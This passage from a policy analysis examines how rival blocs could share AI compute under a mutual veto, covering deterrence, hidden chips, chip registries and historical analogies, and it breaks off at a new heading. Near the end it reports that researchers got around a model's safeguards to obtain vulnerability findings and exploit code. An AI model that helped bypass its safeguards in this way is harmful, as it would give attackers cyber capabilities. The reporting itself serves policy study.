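Under MAIM, which relies on the threat of sabotage, Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to spy on each other's AI projects and respond in stages if one makes a bid for dominance. This escalation ladder starts with cyberattacks and covert interference. It can continue with sabotage of chip supplies and data centres, then missile strikes on data centres and their power plants, and perhaps attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states explain their ladders in advance, make data centres more transparent and build them far from cities.

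The payoff model fits Aarne and Petrie's description of the veto as a less explosive variant of MAIM. A missile strike lowers P(W|D) but raises P(doom) by increasing the risk of war. Withholding a signature can lower P(W|D) without a physical attack.

A joint off-switch would fit near the bottom of the escalation ladder. If B discovered a forbidden run at the shared site, it could refuse one licence, then refuse all licences for frontier training, and then shut down the site. B would have to consider sabotage only if A had broken the locks or moved the work elsewhere. The threat of sabotage could support the veto by covering the chips that B can't stop by refusing a licence. But the threat could also undermine the veto if A came to see each refused licence as the first step towards an attack and prepared for one.

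### Objections to MAIM

Deterrence fails if B does not know what A is doing. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that MAIM depends on states observing one another's progress towards superintelligence, which is harder than its proponents acknowledge. B could attack a harmless project or act only after A has finished. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes and missiles, and that existing tests measure its abilities poorly.

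Supporters of MAIM can reply to the observability objection that their plan includes more transparency in data centres, and that spies may learn enough from a laboratory's staff. Inspectors and signed receipts would reduce the problem at a site A and B shared, but they would not help B find a secret project elsewhere. The objection therefore also applies to the mutual veto, whose weakest point is such a project.

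Another objection is that A will improve its defences if it expects cyberattacks and sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI projects become well protected against both, only the threat of missile strikes remains, and they consider this situation unstable. B would then have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

Supporters could answer by asking states to leave their AI infrastructure vulnerable on purpose. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted something similar in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited their missile defences. But a data centre that is open to a rival's sabotage is also open to criminals and third countries. An agreed off-switch seems a better solution, because A would be vulnerable only to the party it had given the switch and would know what the switch could do.

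Critics also worry that MAIM could cause the conflict it is supposed to prevent. Rendall and colleagues argue that competition over AI would make states less certain about the balance of power and more afraid that it was shifting. After a secret cyberattack, a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had compromised its systems, and both sides could then go to war believing they had a good chance of winning.

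The usual defence is that states would threaten each other anyway. A government that expected a rival to gain permanent dominance would probably consider sabotage even if nobody had written a strategy for it, and discussing the limits in advance would be safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, accept that carefully designed deterrence may have a place alongside cooperation. The defence is stronger for the lower steps of the escalation ladder than for missile strikes, since few governments would let a rival bomb their data centres without retaliating.

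### The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), a 2026 proposal that combines a version of MAIM with shared compute, argues that equal AI capabilities would not be enough to end the competition. Even if A and B had the same model, either could gain an advantage by using it more aggressively, for example by automating factories faster or removing human supervision from its armed forces.

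Under MSADS, states would concentrate most frontier compute in a few secure sites under a new international organisation. Research using more than a set amount of compute could take place only there, and the organisation would lower that threshold as algorithms became more efficient. It would also monitor what the AI systems did, share the resulting technologies among its members and adjust each member's compute quota.

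The organisation could punish a member by restricting its access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to compute. More severe penalties would need the support of more members. A minority of about 30 per cent could also switch off computing infrastructure remotely, and in extreme cases any member state with the means could attack a site with missiles. The sites would be in remote areas to limit casualties.

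Whether the 30 per cent rule creates a mutual veto depends on the number of members. If votes are equal, each of two or three members could use the off-switch alone. With four members, two would have to act together, and with ten, three would. In a ten-member organisation, a defector would therefore need seven other members on its side to be safe from the off-switch. This makes it hard for a defector to protect itself, but a member acting alone could stop the work only by military means.

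The author claims that members would have no rational reason to defect, because they would share the benefits and the organisation would have far more compute than any outsider. In the payoff model, the benefits make cooperation more valuable, and the organisation's compute lowers P(W|D) for a state that leaves with only its own chips. The claim is less convincing for a state that hosts one of the sites. If it seized the chips and broke their locks, its chance of winning could be high, and the others might have to rely on missiles to stop it.

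Getting states to join could also be dangerous. The author wants France, the United Kingdom and other European countries to start a coalition and warn that they might intervene if anyone developed very advanced AI outside a cooperative framework. They would keep the exact thresholds ambiguous so that they would not be committed to attacking whenever someone crossed one. Their responses could include trade restrictions, cyberattacks, sabotage and missile strikes. The author argues that threatened states would eventually issue such warnings anyway and that early warnings would leave more time to negotiate, but is uncertain whether the approach would do more good than harm. A country that took the warnings seriously might join, but it might also speed up its AI programme and protect its data centres against any attack short of a missile strike.

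## Whether a party could do without the shared resource

A veto over the shared site can deter A only if the site can do something for A that A's own chips can't. Suppose a training run takes 100 days on all 1,000,000 shared chips. If speed rises in proportion to the number of chips, the same run would take A 500 days on its 200,000 outside chips and B 1,000 days on its 100,000. Either bloc would also have to stop using those chips for anything else during the run.

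The extra 400 days give B time to respond, but a patient government might accept the delay or settle for a smaller run. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that a country's total number of chips matters less than how many it can bring together for one developer. By its account, China had far fewer chips than the United States but enough to match the largest American training runs, which used about 100,000. CSIS expected matching them to become harder, because a single frontier model might need millions of chips by 2030.

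### Racing on outside compute

If B responds to a breach by closing the site, both blocs have only their outside chips, and A has twice as many as B regardless of the site's size. If the site held 10 million shared chips, both blocs would lose more when it closed, but A would still finish any run in half the time B needed. A government that mainly wants to stay ahead of its rival will therefore care more about this ratio than about the size of the site.

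The ratio changes as the blocs acquire new chips. Suppose each can install 1,000 a day. After t days, A's chips will have done 200,000t + 500t² chip-days of work, which reaches 100 million after about 290 days. B reaches the same total after about 358 days, so A's lead shrinks from 500 days to 68. If only A can install new chips, its lead grows to 710 days. So a bloc with few outside chips but good factories may have less to fear from a closure than one with a large stock it can't replace.

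The United States and China would probably rebuild at different speeds. The think tank IFP estimated that one US export rule could let up to a million chips into China, giving its laboratories about four times as much computing power as Chinese factories could add that year. If an agreement collapsed and the exports stopped, China would lose most of that supply. The United States couldn't expand quickly either. CNAS (2026), another think tank, reports that companies planning to add compute consistently name chip manufacturing capacity as the bottleneck.

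A site with a million chips would also be too small to restrain a superpower that kept the rest of its compute. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that an American national project could assemble the equivalent of about 27 million Nvidia H100 chips, given several years of heavy spending and enough electricity. Such a project could do the 100-day run in about four days.

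### Better algorithms

As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to train a model of a given ability. A threefold gain in efficiency would cut A's run from 500 days to about 167, and B's to about 333. A sixfold gain would cut them to about 83 and 167 days. Using only their own chips, A would need a fivefold gain and B a tenfold gain to finish in 100 days, the time the whole site originally took.

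How soon this happens depends on the rate of progress, which is uncertain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, as near the frontier at about 4 × 10²⁴ training operations. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵, about five times as many. This comparison roughly suggests that the number of operations needed fell by slightly more than half each year. It probably understates progress, since the newer model was also more capable. However, some of the improvement came from better data and from letting the model work longer on each answer, and a defector cut off from other countries' models and research might not progress as fast.

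The following table shows when each bloc could do the original run in 100 days on its outside chips, under three assumed rates:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 28 months | 40 months |
| Threefold | 18 months | 25 months |
| Tenfold | 8 months | 12 months |

Better algorithms speed up work at the shared site too. After a fivefold gain, the site could repeat the original run in 20 days or train a far more capable model in 100 days. If A wants to stay ahead of whatever the blocs can build together, the site remains just as valuable. But if A wants a model with one ability, such as finding flaws in B's military networks, A only has to reach a fixed level of capability, and the veto becomes a weaker deterrent every year.

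A secret improvement would be worse for B than a shared one. If A alone had a sixfold gain, it would finish in 83 days while B still needed 1,000. MIRI's draft agreement therefore restricts research on algorithms as well as training. Inspectors would have to enforce the research restriction largely through interviews and whistleblowers, because a new idea for an algorithm has no physical size or power use for them to detect.

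### Training across scattered sites

The 500-day estimate also assumes that A's outside chips are in one place with fast connections. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that training over ordinary internet connections takes about three times as much compute as training in one data centre, and becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. A's run would then take 1,500 days and B's 3,000.

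Developers have recently trained much larger models this way. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion parameters, seven times as many as the largest decentralised models Ansari mentioned. Participants around the world trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens in return for rewards, joining and leaving as they liked. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. LLaMA-2-70B, a model of similar size that Meta trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 per cent. The decentralised model did slightly worse than Meta's on several other tests, and the two were trained on different data, so the comparison isn't controlled.

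Covenant-72B was still far from the frontier. Judging by its size and the amount of text it was trained on, its training took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1/140 of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the run in the two-bloc example would need about 7,000 times as many operations as Covenant-72B. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that it is unclear how far such methods can keep up with the frontier. Ansari describes a more sceptical view, that large training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if the methods keep improving.

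For the next few years, scattered chips are a poor substitute for a large site, so a bloc would gain a great deal by bringing together at one site the chips it holds outside the shared resource. But inspectors can find one large site much more easily than scattered chips.

### Undeclared chips

A's 200,000 outside chips are only the ones B knows about. The best public estimates of what a government could hide vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

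Koopmanschap and Barten start from an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Researchers could trace 15.7 million of these to the company that owned them, although they had located the data centres of only about 15 per cent. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million chips, or about 5 per cent of the total, unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, which would reach that size only if one government owned every missing chip.

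Detection also depends on the size of individual sites. Satellites reliably pick out data centres with the power of 10,000 H100s or more, mainly by their cooling equipment, but are much less useful below that size. This threshold comes from one study that used public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten say inspectors can't rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state actively conceals it, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

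Smuggling shows how many chips can escape a control that only one side wants. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 per cent interval 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. One estimate started with the nearly 300,000 that indictments and press reports alleged were diverted, and reached about 530,000 after adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases. A second, based on the number and size of sellers in the Chinese resale market, was about 700,000. Both depend heavily on guesses about how much smuggling goes undetected.

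Smuggled chips aren't necessarily hidden from the Chinese government, and selling them isn't illegal in China. If China wanted to keep an agreement, its police and tax officials could help find the chips, but if it intended to cheat, it could use the same officials to protect its secret stock.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, gives the most optimistic estimate. It expects the United States and China to be able to track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed to the scenario. The remaining 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 chips, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's total. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the same plan, say that large data centres suitable for declaration hold about 99 per cent of AI compute.

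If A added hidden chips to its 200,000 declared ones, and each had the power of an H100, its run would take this long:

| Hidden chips | Where the number comes from | Days if all chips are together | Days if scattered at three times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Lower end of what one concealed site might hold | 476 | 1,429 |
| 100,000 | Upper end for one concealed site | 333 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1.5 per cent of chips worldwide | 200 | 600 |
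| 660,000 | Epoch AI's median for smuggling into China | 116 | 349 |
| 1,000,000 | Koopmanschap and Barten's rough upper limit | 83 | 250 |

A single hidden site therefore changes little, but several hundred thousand hidden chips could make the veto nearly useless against a run of this size. Party A would probably have to scatter that many chips, so the last column is more realistic.

The AI Futures Project is much less worried about the missing 1.5 per cent. According to Astral Codex Ten, the group calculates that a secret project on those chips would need more than a decade to achieve a decisive advantage. The table covers one training run, whereas the group is estimating how long the whole research programme would take to produce AI that can rapidly improve itself. The estimate also depends on how many discoveries the secret project could copy from everyone else.

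### Registries and inspections

A register of chips would stop the hidden stock from growing. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, they only have to search for the chips that existed when the agreement began. Those chips will wear out and fall behind newer ones. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such a register.

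*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also recommends tracking chips and their supply chain instead of relying on a search for secret data centres, because many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might contribute to one large run. Inspectors would use both methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests asking suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment for their records, which could reveal a site whose chips were never registered.

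Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could verify the pooling of AI resources today, since a shared institution normally shows its members how it uses their contributions. They think states could verify rules about what data centres compute only after several years of serious work. They assume that algorithms may improve quickly and that scattered training will work almost as well as training in one place, so their conclusion doesn't depend on optimism about either. But a mutual veto also requires A to show B that it has no chips outside the pool, which is far harder than showing B the million chips at the site.

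### Pooling nearly all large clusters

MIRI's draft would leave very little compute outside the system. It requires every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. According to notes on the draft at If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, the limit is 16 because few hobbyists own a cluster that size, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Such a cluster would also need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level above which the draft bans training.

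Large data centres could stay where they are and keep their private owners. Smaller clusters might have to move into them, with the owners using their chips remotely, as cloud customers already do. According to the notes, governments would probably locate the large sites within days or weeks but need longer to move the smaller clusters, because the receiving sites may have to expand. The notes describe clusters of 100,000 chips as easy to find and clusters of 10,000 as probably easy too. It is unclear how easy clusters of 1,000 would be to find, and those below 100 may be quite difficult.

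A staged version would start with the sites that inspectors can find most easily. Owners of more than 100,000 chips might have 10 days to declare them, and owners of more than 10,000 another 30 days. According to the notes, this would give a state more time to hide its smaller clusters. An agreement that covered everything at once would instead contain rules that nobody could yet check.

Consolidation would reduce A's outside compute, though it would not by itself let B stop A's chips. Suppose it left A with 20,000 chips outside the veto instead of 200,000. The run would then take A 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years, and A would need a fiftyfold gain in algorithmic efficiency to finish in 100 days. If efficiency tripled every year, that gain would take about three and a half years, compared with one and a half if A had kept 200,000 chips. Because efficiency gains compound, cutting outside compute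 to a tenth would add a fixed delay of about two years, and cutting it to a hundredth would add about four.

Pooling also makes a collapse of the agreement more dangerous. A discussion of further research on *Plan A* cites the researcher Tom Davidson, who calls compute held back by rules "dry tinder", because its owners could quickly redirect it to dangerous research if the rules failed. The suggested remedy is to limit the total amount of compute and rely less on restricting algorithms. A and B would then have to make fewer chips and give up harmless uses of them too.

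### Seizure of the site

The shared site is the largest stock of chips A could acquire. If the whole site were on A's territory and A could unlock it, A would have 1,200,000 chips and finish the run in 83 days, while B would need 1,000 days on its own chips. If each bloc had contributed half of the site's chips, pooling would have increased A's advantage in chips from 7:6 to 12:1.

Dividing the site between the blocs would limit what either could seize. With 500,000 shared chips on each side of the border, A could take its half and finish in 143 days, while B took the other half and finished in 167. The blocs would return to their original ratio of seven to six. They could still use the two halves for one run, since links between large data centres can be much faster than ordinary internet connections. Rahman cites an earlier analysis that found it technically feasible to train a model across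 23 large data centres joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable.

Dividing the shared resource by territory protects B from being left far behind, but it doesn't preserve B's veto. If both blocs seize their halves and can unlock them, neither can stop the other. B keeps its veto only if the chips in A's half depend on something that A can't seize, such as licences signed by computers on B's territory. The locks must also withstand A's engineers for as long as A would need to replace the chips.

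A host could also copy the partly trained weights and finish the run on its outside chips. If A copied them on day 80, finishing would take another 100 days. Plan A would make such theft harder by giving data centres so little outgoing bandwidth that copying the weights over the network would take decades, and by searching people for storage devices as they leave. Guards who answered only to the host would do little to stop the host's own government, so B would still need its own staff there or a split key.

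A flaw in the locks that only A knows about would have much the same effect as seizing a site that only A can unlock. If it freed the 500,000 shared chips on A's territory, A could finish in 143 days. B's half would still be locked, so B would need 1,000 days on its outside chips unless it could quickly remove the locks. Dividing the site would then protect B less than one would expect from the numbers of chips. The blocs could pay independent engineers to look for flaws and report them to both sides at once, though neither could be sure that the other had reported everything its own engineers found.

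### A supply chain that neither bloc controls alone

Any bloc that leaves will eventually need new chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe how few companies can supply them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and does most of the packaging that joins them to memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a secret factory could not produce frontier AI chips today and probably won't be able to for some years. If developers came to need much less compute, simpler chips from a smaller factory might be enough, but by then hidden data centres would already be the greater problem.

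This concentration makes inspection easier, but it doesn't make the two sides equally dependent. Most of these companies are in the United States or countries friendly to it. The United States has used that position to restrict exports, which is a one-sided veto. China has responded by building up its own suppliers, and it needs a shared site less as they add factories.

In a supply chain that supported a mutual veto, each bloc would depend on the other for some essential step. One might make the memory and the other do the packaging, so that neither could expand its compute outside the shared resource after a break. The United States would have to give up part of its present advantage to create such a chain, and each bloc would be tempted to stockpile parts or secretly learn the step it lacked.

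Plan A instead proposes joint control of the existing factories. Each government would order its chip companies to sell only to licensed customers and would let the other government's auditors check compliance. A could expel the auditors and keep the output of its own factories, but B would know at once. If those factories made 1,000 chips a day, A would need 500 days to replace its half of the shared site.

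## Whether a party would use its veto

Even if A can't do without the shared site, B's veto deters A only if A thinks B might use it, though A doesn't have to be certain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defecting A has a 0.8 chance of winning a race if B lets A's chips run and a 0.5 chance if B stops them by refusing to sign. In Aarne and Petrie's payoff model, with a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, an A that values winning at 1.5 defects only if its chance of winning is above 0.74, so a 20 per cent chance that B will refuse is enough to deter it. If A values winning at 2, the limit is 0.56, and B has to be more than 80 per cent likely to refuse.

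B would have to decide whether to use its veto after A had already broken the agreement. By then the threat has failed to deter A, and B would lose something by carrying it out. B's officials may prefer to complain, accept a promise of better behaviour and keep the site running. If A expects this, it has little reason to fear the veto.

### What makes a refusal believable

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that someone who makes a threat often has no wish to carry it out when the time comes, and that an opponent who knows this will ignore it. His remedy was commitment, which means giving up the freedom to back down. The threatener has to do this before the other side acts, and the other side has to know about it.

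B needs less commitment if it would lose little by refusing. A may therefore believe a threat to block one disputed run but dismiss a threat to close the whole site, because B would lose most of its own compute. Schelling also suggested dividing a large threat into a series of small ones, so that the threatener can show its resolve early without losing much. B would do this if it began by refusing a single licence and closed the site only as a last resort. However, a patient defector might decide that defecting is worth the early penalties.

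A also has to know what will make B refuse. "No run above 2 × 10²⁷ operations" and "no licence without last week's receipts" are clear triggers. A ban on "reckless research" would let A take slightly greater risks each time, and B's officials could always find a reason to wait for a worse case. But a precise limit may encourage A to go right up to it, and some dangerous work may stay below any limit that the blocs can write down.

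Expiring licences can provide some of the commitment Schelling had in mind, because even a divided or frightened government can refuse by doing nothing. B loses this advantage if its computers sign every renewal automatically, because someone then has to stop them. B could instead program them to sign only when A's receipts match the approved job, and show A the program. If B's leaders could quickly override the program, A might still expect them to give in and renew. A law requiring a parliamentary vote before B could resume signing would make the refusal more believable, but also make a mistaken refusal harder to correct.

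Finally, B must still be able to use its veto after any first move by A. Schelling described how two sides can attack each other only because each fears that the other will strike first and gain from it. The same could happen at the shared site if whoever moved first could seize the other's signing computers. If each bloc keeps its own signing computers on its own territory, neither gains much by moving first, as long as the locks hold.

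### Hostages in exchange

The economist Oliver Williamson studied a similar problem between companies in *Credible Commitments* (1983). A supplier may hesitate to buy special equipment for one customer, because the equipment loses most of its value if the customer cancels. The customer can reassure the supplier by handing over a "hostage", something valuable that the customer will lose if it cancels.

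The supplier may then be tempted to keep the hostage by making it look as if the customer has broken the contract. Williamson's solution is to choose a hostage that is worth a lot to its owner and little to its holder. In his example, a king loves two daughters equally and has to send one to a rival court. He should send the less beautiful one, because the rival will be less tempted to keep her. Companies can also exchange hostages. Williamson discusses oil companies that supply each other in different regions, so each depends on the other's deliveries.

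If half of A's chips were on B's territory, they would be poor hostages, because B could seize them and, if it broke the locks, use them. Chips on A's own territory that need B's signature to keep running would be better hostages, because B could stop them but not use them itself. The comparison with trade is limited, though, because in a race anything that slows A helps B. B may therefore want to stop A's chips even if it can do nothing else with them.

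A's power to veto B's runs in return discourages B from inventing a breach, but less so when B has no run in progress. If B has just finished a 90-day training run and A is halfway through one, B can stop A's run without risking its own. The blocs could reduce this temptation by scheduling their largest runs at the same time.

### False alarms and retaliation

Rare breaches are hard to identify with confidence, even with good checks. Suppose one training run in 100 is a breach, and the blocs' checks flag 90 per cent of breaches and 5 per cent of honest runs. Out of 10,000 runs, the checks would flag 90 breaches and 495 honest runs, so only about 15 per cent of flagged runs would be breaches. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also flagged a run, the probability that it was a breach would rise to about 77 per cent.

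The evidence B needs depends on what refusing will cost. Suppose that stopping a real breach is worth 10 units to B, while refusing to sign for the disputed run costs 1 unit and closing the site costs 5:

| Evidence | Chance of a breach | Expected benefit of stopping it | Refuse one run (cost 1)? | Close the site (cost 5)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.1 | No | No |
| One check flags the run | 15% | 1.5 | Yes | No |
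| Two independent checks flag it | 77% | 7.7 | Yes | Yes |

A party can therefore use a narrow veto on much weaker evidence. However, B would then stop more than five honest runs for every real breach, and A would find it hard to tell whether B was being cautious or harassing it. If the two checks rely on the same faulty sensor, the second alarm adds almost no evidence.

A may respond to any refusal by blocking one of B's runs, and an innocent A has more reason to feel wronged than a guilty one. If each refusal leads to another, work at the site could stop even though neither bloc has cheated. B may also ignore a real breach because it fears this outcome. In the table, B's loss from refusing one run would rise from 1 to 2 if it expected to lose a similar run in return, and a single alarm would no longer justify refusing.

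Compensation could make mistakes easier to forgive. If B stopped 400,000 of A's chips for seven days and A turned out to be innocent, A would have lost 2.8 million chip-days. B could make up for this by lending A 100,000 chips for 28 days. Having to compensate A would give B a reason not to invent breaches, but it would also make B hesitate longer before acting on a suspicion. The blocs would still need a way to agree that A was innocent.

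### Dual-key missiles and coded locks

Britain and the United States shared control of nuclear missiles from 1959 to 1963. The United States supplied 60 Thor missiles, which Royal Air Force crews operated from bases in eastern England. The United States kept ownership and custody of the warheads because US law forbade the government to give them away. An agreement of February 1958 required the two governments to decide jointly on any launch.

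Each nuclear launch required a British officer's key to start the launch and an American officer's key to arm the warhead. This joint permission was a mutual veto, and it had several of the features that make refusal believable. The veto had a narrow target, either officer could block a nuclear strike by doing nothing, and refusing to start a nuclear war involved little sacrifice.

But the veto covered only these missiles. The United States had bombers and missiles elsewhere, and Britain had its own bombers and bombs. Either country could have gone to war without turning a key, much as A could train a model on its outside chips. The Thors would also have been of little use after a Soviet first strike, because they stood above ground and took about 15 minutes to prepare.

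American custody was weaker elsewhere in Europe. In late 1960, members of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy visited NATO bases where allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs stood ready for take-off. Harold Agnew, a physicist who travelled with them, later recalled a single young American soldier with a rifle guarding such aircraft. The United States formally had custody of the bombs, but the soldier could hardly have stopped a determined allied pilot from taking off, or allied troops from seizing the bombs on their government's orders.

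The committee and weapons scientists pressed for a technical barrier. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered the installation of permissive action links on American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. An ally that seized a locked bomb would still need a code that the Americans held elsewhere. Later versions disabled the weapon after several wrong attempts. The locks were not installed in time for the Cuban missile crisis that October. Kennedy was worried about the American missiles in Turkey and Italy, so he had their custodians told to disable them if anyone tried to fire them without his authority.

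The locks made America's veto more likely to hold if an ally moved first, but gave the ally no equivalent veto. An ally could refuse to fly its own aircraft, but the United States could then move the bomb to an American one. Britain faced this imbalance again in 1983, when American cruise missiles arrived at Greenham Common without a British key. Margaret Thatcher's government relied on an understanding that the two countries would decide jointly whether to use the missiles. Opponents wanted a physical key because the United States might not keep a promise to consult in a crisis.

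The change from guards to codes is the most useful part of this history for A and B because it supports keeping B's signing keys away from the chips. Staff at a site on A's territory are in much the same position as the soldier with the rifle. But a lock on a stolen bomb mainly has to delay the thief until troops can recover or destroy it, whereas B has no troops in A's country, and A's engineers could work on the chips for months. The allies also shared an enemy and never tried to launch against each other's wishes, so no government had to veto a launch that its partner wanted.

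### The International Space Station after February 2022

The International Space Station put rivals in a position closer to that of A and B, because neither the American nor the Russian half was designed to operate alone. The American side supplied much of the Russian segment's electricity, as well as the large gyroscopes that normally control the station's orientation. Russia supplied most of the propulsion, using engines and visiting cargo ships to raise the station's orbit, which thin air constantly lowers, and to move the station out of the way of debris.

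On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, President Biden announced sanctions that he said would damage Russia's aerospace industry, including its space programme. Dmitry Rogozin, head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, asked publicly who would prevent the International Space Station from falling on the United States or Europe if cooperation ended. In March he stopped the sale of Russian rocket engines to American companies, and in April he said normal cooperation on the station depended on lifting the sanctions. In July his successor, Yuri Borisov, told President Putin that Russia would leave the project "after 2024".

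Russia never cut off the station's propulsion, and the United States never cut off its electricity. On 30 March, the American astronaut Mark Vande Hei returned to Earth in a Russian capsule with two Russian colleagues. In July, the two agencies agreed to carry each other's crew members, and both did so that autumn. Russia confirmed in 2023 that it would take part until 2028, although the sanctions remained in force.

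Mutual dependence probably helped to preserve the station, but it also made Rogozin's threat hard to believe, because carrying it out would have endangered Russian cosmonauts and left Russia without a space station. The countries had other reasons to continue, including prestige and decades of cooperation between their engineers, and nobody can tell how they would have behaved if each half had been able to fly alone. Using a veto over their whole site might harm A and B so much that the site would survive every quarrel and the veto would deter nothing.

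The station did not prevent the invasion. Its value to Russia was small compared with what Putin hoped to gain in Ukraine, and the United States had never promised to withhold its cooperation if Russia attacked a neighbour. After the invasion, Washington's export controls still allowed for work on the station. A veto can't deter conduct if no party has threatened to use it in response. Similarly, A and B could keep operating a shared site peacefully while racing each other on chips outside it.

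Each side's dependence could also change. In June 2022, an American Cygnus cargo ship raised the International Space Station's orbit, an operation NASA had planned before Russia invaded Ukraine. A SpaceX Dragon capsule also raised the orbit in 2024. Neither ship could fully replace the Russian engines, but a threat to withhold propulsion is weaker once the other side has begun to replace it.

### The US directive on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

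In June 2026, the US government used a one-sided veto over two frontier models from the American company Anthropic. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a public model with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

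Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its other models remained available. Greenberg Traurig points out that many companies build such models into their own software, so an employee abroad might use one without logging in to it. The government's target was fairly specific, but Anthropic could not separate the people the order covered from other users.

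The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of its security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. The company later tested the examples on other models and reported that several weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the exploit code.

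If Anthropic is right, the directive was close to a false alarm, and blocking Fable 5 did little to keep these abilities from attackers. The company had an obvious interest in saying so. The government may also have feared that the same method would unlock more dangerous abilities, and it had to decide before anyone had fully investigated. An approver in a mutual veto would also have to choose between acting early and waiting for evidence.

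The government's legal authority was also uncertain. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the Commerce Department required a licence before Anthropic could give any foreign person access. The department had previously advised companies that using software remotely was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. One of Anthropic's customers, which had employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel the order. Under a mutual veto, A would have to consider whether B's courts might force B to sign.

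On 26 June, the government exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the public model was unavailable for 18 days. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, faster reports of serious safeguard failures, and computing capacity for testing and research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the government dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic made these commitments.

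Other states had no part in the decision. The European Commission said it was studying the effects on European users. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. He called the affair a further reason to strengthen Europe's technological sovereignty.

European researchers disagreed about what to do next. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin argued that Europe should build and run its own capable models. That would make Europe less dependent on the American models, but Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen warned that Europe lacked the large data centres and electricity to do it. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could compete and proposed securing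 access through contracts, investment in data centres and credible trade threats. His plan would give Europe something to withhold in return, which would bring the relationship closer to a mutual veto.

The cut-off may also have reduced America's influence elsewhere. In Tech Policy Press, Mark MacCarthy argued that Washington would now struggle to persuade other countries to give up Chinese models, since American ones might be cut off suddenly. Using a veto can make the next threat more believable, but it also gives everyone else a reason to find a substitute first.

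The episode shows that a government will sometimes cut off an important AI service within days, on disputed evidence and with some harm to its own citizens and companies. It is much weaker evidence of how B would behave in a mutual veto. The United States had little reason to fear that Europe would shut down an equally important model in reply, whereas B would have to expect that from A. The foreign users also hadn't broken an agreement. The concessions came from Anthropic, an American company under American law, so the case can't show whether a veto would restrain a rival state.

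### OpenAI and Cursor

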